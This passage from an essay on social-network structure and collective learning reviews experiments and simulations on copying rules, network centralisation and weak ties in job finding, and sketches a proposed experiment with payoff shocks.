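Separation did help in an experiment that Derex and Boyd (2016) reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They put 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations, one of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another of which unlocked B1. The best remedy that used A1 unlocked A2, and the best that used A2 unlocked A3. The B ingredients worked the same way. To get beyond the third level, a student needed both A3 and B3.

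In 12 of the groups, everyone saw the remedies and scores of all five others after every trial. Each of the other 12 groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 trials the students saw only their partner's results. After that, each student in turn made one three-trial visit to another pair and then returned to their own.

| Groups that discovered | All six connected | Three pairs with visits |
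|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both ingredients, but none of the fully connected groups did. If the pattern of contact made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 such experiments. All seven groups then combined A3 with B3 and reached the fourth level.

The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials. When somebody discovered a useful ingredient, the others adopted it within two trials in almost 70% of cases. The whole group was soon following one path, and starting on the other would have lowered its scores for a while.

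Rare contact did not always preserve diversity either. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but after a visit the less successful pairs switched to the better one. The same thing happens to equal islands when news crosses a weak link before the State has time to change.

The visits resemble weak links with a back-off period, but they help by letting players combine partial solutions, as in the simulated organisation of Fang and colleagues. The pairs had both fewer contacts and a long initial period of isolation, so the result cannot show which mattered more. Players also could not lose an ingredient once they had it. Derex and Boyd expect that small isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose skills more often, and therefore expect an intermediate amount of contact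 to be best.

### Copying the best or copying the majority

Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to the difference between the tasks. On the oil map, a player stuck on a low peak can drill anywhere next, and one lucky try can lead the whole group to a higher one. In the remedy task, players can't reach the best combinations until they have advanced along both paths.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, give a different explanation: it depends on whom people copy. They simulated 100 agents on ten networks, including a complete graph, a lattice and the eight networks from the oil experiment. The problem had 15 yes-or-no parts, so there were 32,768 possible solutions. In each of 200 rounds, an agent looked at a few of its contacts and picked out one of their solutions according to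 one of two rules:

- Best member: pick the solution with the highest payoff.
- Conformity: pick the most common solution.

Under either rule, the agent adopted this solution only if it scored higher than the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent tried changing one part of its own solution and kept the change if it raised the score.

When the task had several peaks and each agent sampled three contacts per round, inefficient networks did better under the best-member rule, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while efficient networks did better under conformity, as in the oil experiment. These results are averages over 1,000 runs.

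Under the best-member rule, a good solution spreads so quickly that agents may stop searching too soon, and a slow network delays this. Under conformity, good solutions can spread too slowly, because a new and better solution is rare at first and so is seldom the most common one among an agent's contacts. Agents therefore spend more time searching on their own, and good solutions need an efficient network to spread. A group does badly when the rule and the network both speed up the spread of solutions, or when both prolong the search.

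On these hard problems, conformity with three contacts gave better final results than the best-member rule on every network. Under both rules, agents did worse when they looked at nine contacts than when they looked at three. When the problem had only one peak, every rule eventually led to the best solution, and the best-member rule was the fastest.

Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal when they ran their agents on the oil map. The copying rule can therefore reverse the ranking of networks without any change in the task, which Derex and Boyd's explanation does not allow for. It is less certain that the copying rule did so in the oil experiment. Participants there were disproportionately likely to copy a drilling site if two or all three of their neighbours were using it, which looks like conformity, but Barkoczi and Galesic inferred the rule afterwards from participants' behaviour.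 Mason and Watts did not assign copying rules to their participants, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of conformity from the effects of participants' other behaviour.

People probably use a mixture of rules. In *Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group*, Wisdom, Song and Goldstone (2013) found that participants considered how well their peers' solutions scored, how popular parts of those solutions were, and how similar the solutions were to their own.

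Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical modelling problems and adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions than groups with efficient ones. This result agrees with the best-member simulations, but it does not show that the data scientists copied their best contact, because Barkoczi and Galesic's conformists also reject any solution worse than their own.

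*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes a more recent simulation in which contacts can also help each other find improvements. Sixteen agents search a landscape with many peaks, and each has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some solutions that other agents cannot. An agent that copies moves to its best contact's position if that is the best option it knows of. An agent that collaborates stays where it is and asks its contacts which improvements they can see from there.

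A line did better than a complete graph when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. Copying raised the average payoff but lowered the best one, because agents who copied together explored fewer solutions than 16 agents working alone. Akçakır and colleagues suggest that collaboration can reconcile Mason and Watts's result with Lazer and Friedman's. Collaboration may explain why close contact helps a research team, but it fits the oil experiment less well, because those participants saw only one another's drilling sites and earnings and could not exchange advice.

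The copying rule also matters for the town and its hermits, because the model of Acemoglu and colleagues has no conformists. A townsperson who considered only the most common crop among his contacts would ignore a hermit who did better, and the town would lose the benefit of having hermits. Conformity helps agents with 15 interacting choices because it keeps them searching. Farmers with only two crops have no further solutions to discover, so conformity would mostly make them slower to adopt the better crop.

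### Groups whose first answer turns out to be wrong

To track a changing State, a group has to give up an action that everyone agrees on. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, tested how well different networks do this. They recruited 1,620 people online and gave groups of nine a murder mystery to solve in 15 minutes. Participants searched for clues, sent them to their neighbours and registered an answer that their neighbours could see. They earned money for as long as their registered answer was correct.

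The early clues pointed to an innocent suspect. After five minutes, participants could get new clues that were enough to identify the murderer, but fewer than 10% had the right answer during the next five minutes. After ten minutes, everyone received a message that ruled out that suspect. Many then changed their answers, but a sizeable minority kept a wrong answer until the end.

Shore and colleagues ran 30 trials on each of six networks. The hub-and-spoke network is a star with one person at its centre. In the core-periphery network, a central group is linked to outer people who are not linked to one another. In two other versions of this network, information flowed mainly inwards or mainly outwards. For comparison, the researchers also formed artificial groups from participants who had received no information from anyone else.

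| Network | Average number right at the end, out of 9 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Core-periphery, both directions | 4.4 | 4 |
| Core-periphery, mainly inwards | 4.0 | 4 |
| Complete graph | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked cliques of three | 3.2 | 3 |
| Isolated people | 3.2 | 3 |
| Core-periphery, mainly outwards | 3.1 | 2.5 |

On the complete graph, an average of 3.5 people per trial were right, but the median was only 1. In at least half of the trials, no more than one person was right, while in many others most of the group was right. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the members of a component are likewise either all right or all wrong.

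The difference in averages between the hub-and-spoke network and the complete graph is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, so it could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference is stronger in the worst trials. At the 25th percentile of trials, the estimated number of people who were right is about 2.4 for the hub-and-spoke network and 0.9 for the complete graph. At the 75th percentile, it is about 6.5 for both. The hub-and-spoke network's advantage therefore came from having fewer very bad trials.

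Shore and colleagues attribute this to the outer people, who were less likely than others to copy their neighbours' answers. The centre therefore saw correct answers among its neighbours even when its own answer was wrong, and could pass them on. This worked only if information reached the centre. When it flowed mainly outwards, the groups did no better than isolated people. The model's star has the same requirement, since outer people who dissent can't help the rest of the group if no one hears from them.

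Unlike hermits, the outer people in this experiment were not worse off for their position. On average 4.7 people were right, and at most one of them was the person at the centre, so at least 46% of the outer people were right, compared with 35% of isolated people. The outer people could find clues for themselves, which hermits cannot do, and their link to the centre was always open.

Shore and colleagues also expected people in the centre to adopt the right answer more readily after more than one outer person had adopted it, and they report evidence of this. Someone at the centre of a hub-and-spoke network has eight outer neighbours and may well see a second one change, but a townsperson with a weak link to one hermit has nobody else to confirm the news. If real townspeople want confirmation, linking several hermits to the same person may work better than spreading them across the town, although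 in the model it makes no difference which townsperson a hermit knows.

The mystery differs from a payoff shock because the murderer stays the same and only the evidence changes. The evidence changes once, and everyone gets a message that there is something new to consider, whereas farmers get no notice of a shock. *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023), the published version, presents the experiment as a study of adaptation. The experiment is good evidence that a star network can help a group abandon a mistaken consensus, but it does not test whether the group would stay ready for the next change.

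In an online experiment by Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland, 699 people chose repeatedly among three slot machines, and partway through, a different machine became the best. Participants saw how many others in their group had chosen each machine, but not what those people had won. They relied more on others when the machines were hard to tell apart and when the group was large, so large groups with a hard choice ran the greatest risk of settling on a worse machine. Everyone in a group saw the same information, so the experiment compared group sizes and levels of difficulty, not network shapes.

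### Weak ties and new jobs

Granovetter could not tell whether acquaintances supplied so many job tips because each was more useful than a friend or because people have more acquaintances than friends. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) used far better data, from experiments in which LinkedIn, a professional networking site, randomly varied its recommendations of new contacts, so some members received more suggestions of people to whom they would have only a weak tie.

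The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years, during which members formed 2 billion new ties and took 600,000 new jobs. That is about 3,300 new ties for every new job, so such a study has to be very large. The outcome was job transmission. Rajkumar's example, quoted in Yale Scientific, is whether someone who connects with you now joins your company a year later. Members still decided whom to accept as a contact, but because chance determined the recommendations, the researchers could separate the effect of the ties from the possibility that people who make many weak ties are better at finding jobs anyway.

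When Rajkumar and colleagues measured the strength of a tie by the number of contacts two people had in common, moderately weak ties led to more job moves than either strong ties or the very weakest ones. When they measured it by how much the two people interacted on the site, the weakest ties led to the most job moves. Weak ties increased job moves in more digital industries, while strong ties increased them in less digital ones.

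Because of these qualifications, people cite the experiment on both sides of the debate. MIT News quotes Aral, one of the researchers, as saying that it contradicts the "paradox of weak ties", the idea that strong ties are more useful for finding work. *The not-so-forbidden triad*, an article on the assumptions behind Granovetter's theory, lists it among recent studies whose findings contradict the prediction that weak ties provide new information. The article also cites a review by Kim and Fernandez (2023), who suggest that weak ties are often not bridges and that even those that are may be less useful than strong ties. A very weak tie may connect a member to a part of the labour market where nobody else knows her, but the contact may not help because he barely knows her either. Weak links in the model don't have this drawback, because the information they carry is always accurate and the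 receiver always believes it.

The LinkedIn experiments are strong evidence that people can get useful news through their weak ties, but much weaker evidence about how a whole population fares. If two members want the same vacancy and one hears of it first through a new contact, that member may get the job instead of the other, and the number of people in good jobs may stay the same. By contrast, a farmer who learns that maize is better does not prevent anyone else from growing it. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, slow links help because they keep people doing different things, but the experiments did not measure whether weak ties had this effect.

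### An experiment with payoff shocks and two kinds of link

None of these experiments has both a better action that keeps changing and a mix of strong and weak links. An experiment with both could offer two options, with the better one always paying one point more. The two payoffs would also have to rise and fall together from round to round, so that participants could not tell from their own earnings which option was better. Each round would have a one in ten chance of an unannounced payoff shock. Participants would see their strongly linked neighbours' choices and earnings every round, and those of a weakly linked contact only occasionally.

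The experimenters would compare three networks: one large component, several equal components with weak links between them, and a large component with single outsiders. They would record the share of participants choosing the better option over the whole session. They could test the back-off period by running the last network with and without it.

Each session would need several hundred rounds, because it has to contain many back-off periods. A back-off period helps only if it usually outlasts a change in which option is better, and such a change would happen once every 20 rounds on average. Starting half of the outsiders on each option would also save time, because in the model diversity can take a very long time to establish itself when everyone starts out alike.

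The result would depend heavily on how often people try the other option unprompted. Suppose 40 participants form one component and each tries it once in 100 rounds. With a shock every ten rounds, there would be four trials per shock. The formula for a single component then gives S = 0.9, which leaves little room for outsiders to improve it. If people rely on others to try the option, as the forward-looking farmers in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model do, trials could be much rarer and S close to 1/2. Mason and Watts found that exploration varied with the network, so the experimenters would have to count trials separately in each network. They could also charge a fee for switching in some sessions to see whether the star's advantage appears as trials become rare.

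They would also need to record what participants do after hearing news from an outsider. If participants wait for a second person to confirm the news, or return to the majority's option before their neighbours have reacted, a large component could stay on the worse option even if many outsiders choose the better one.
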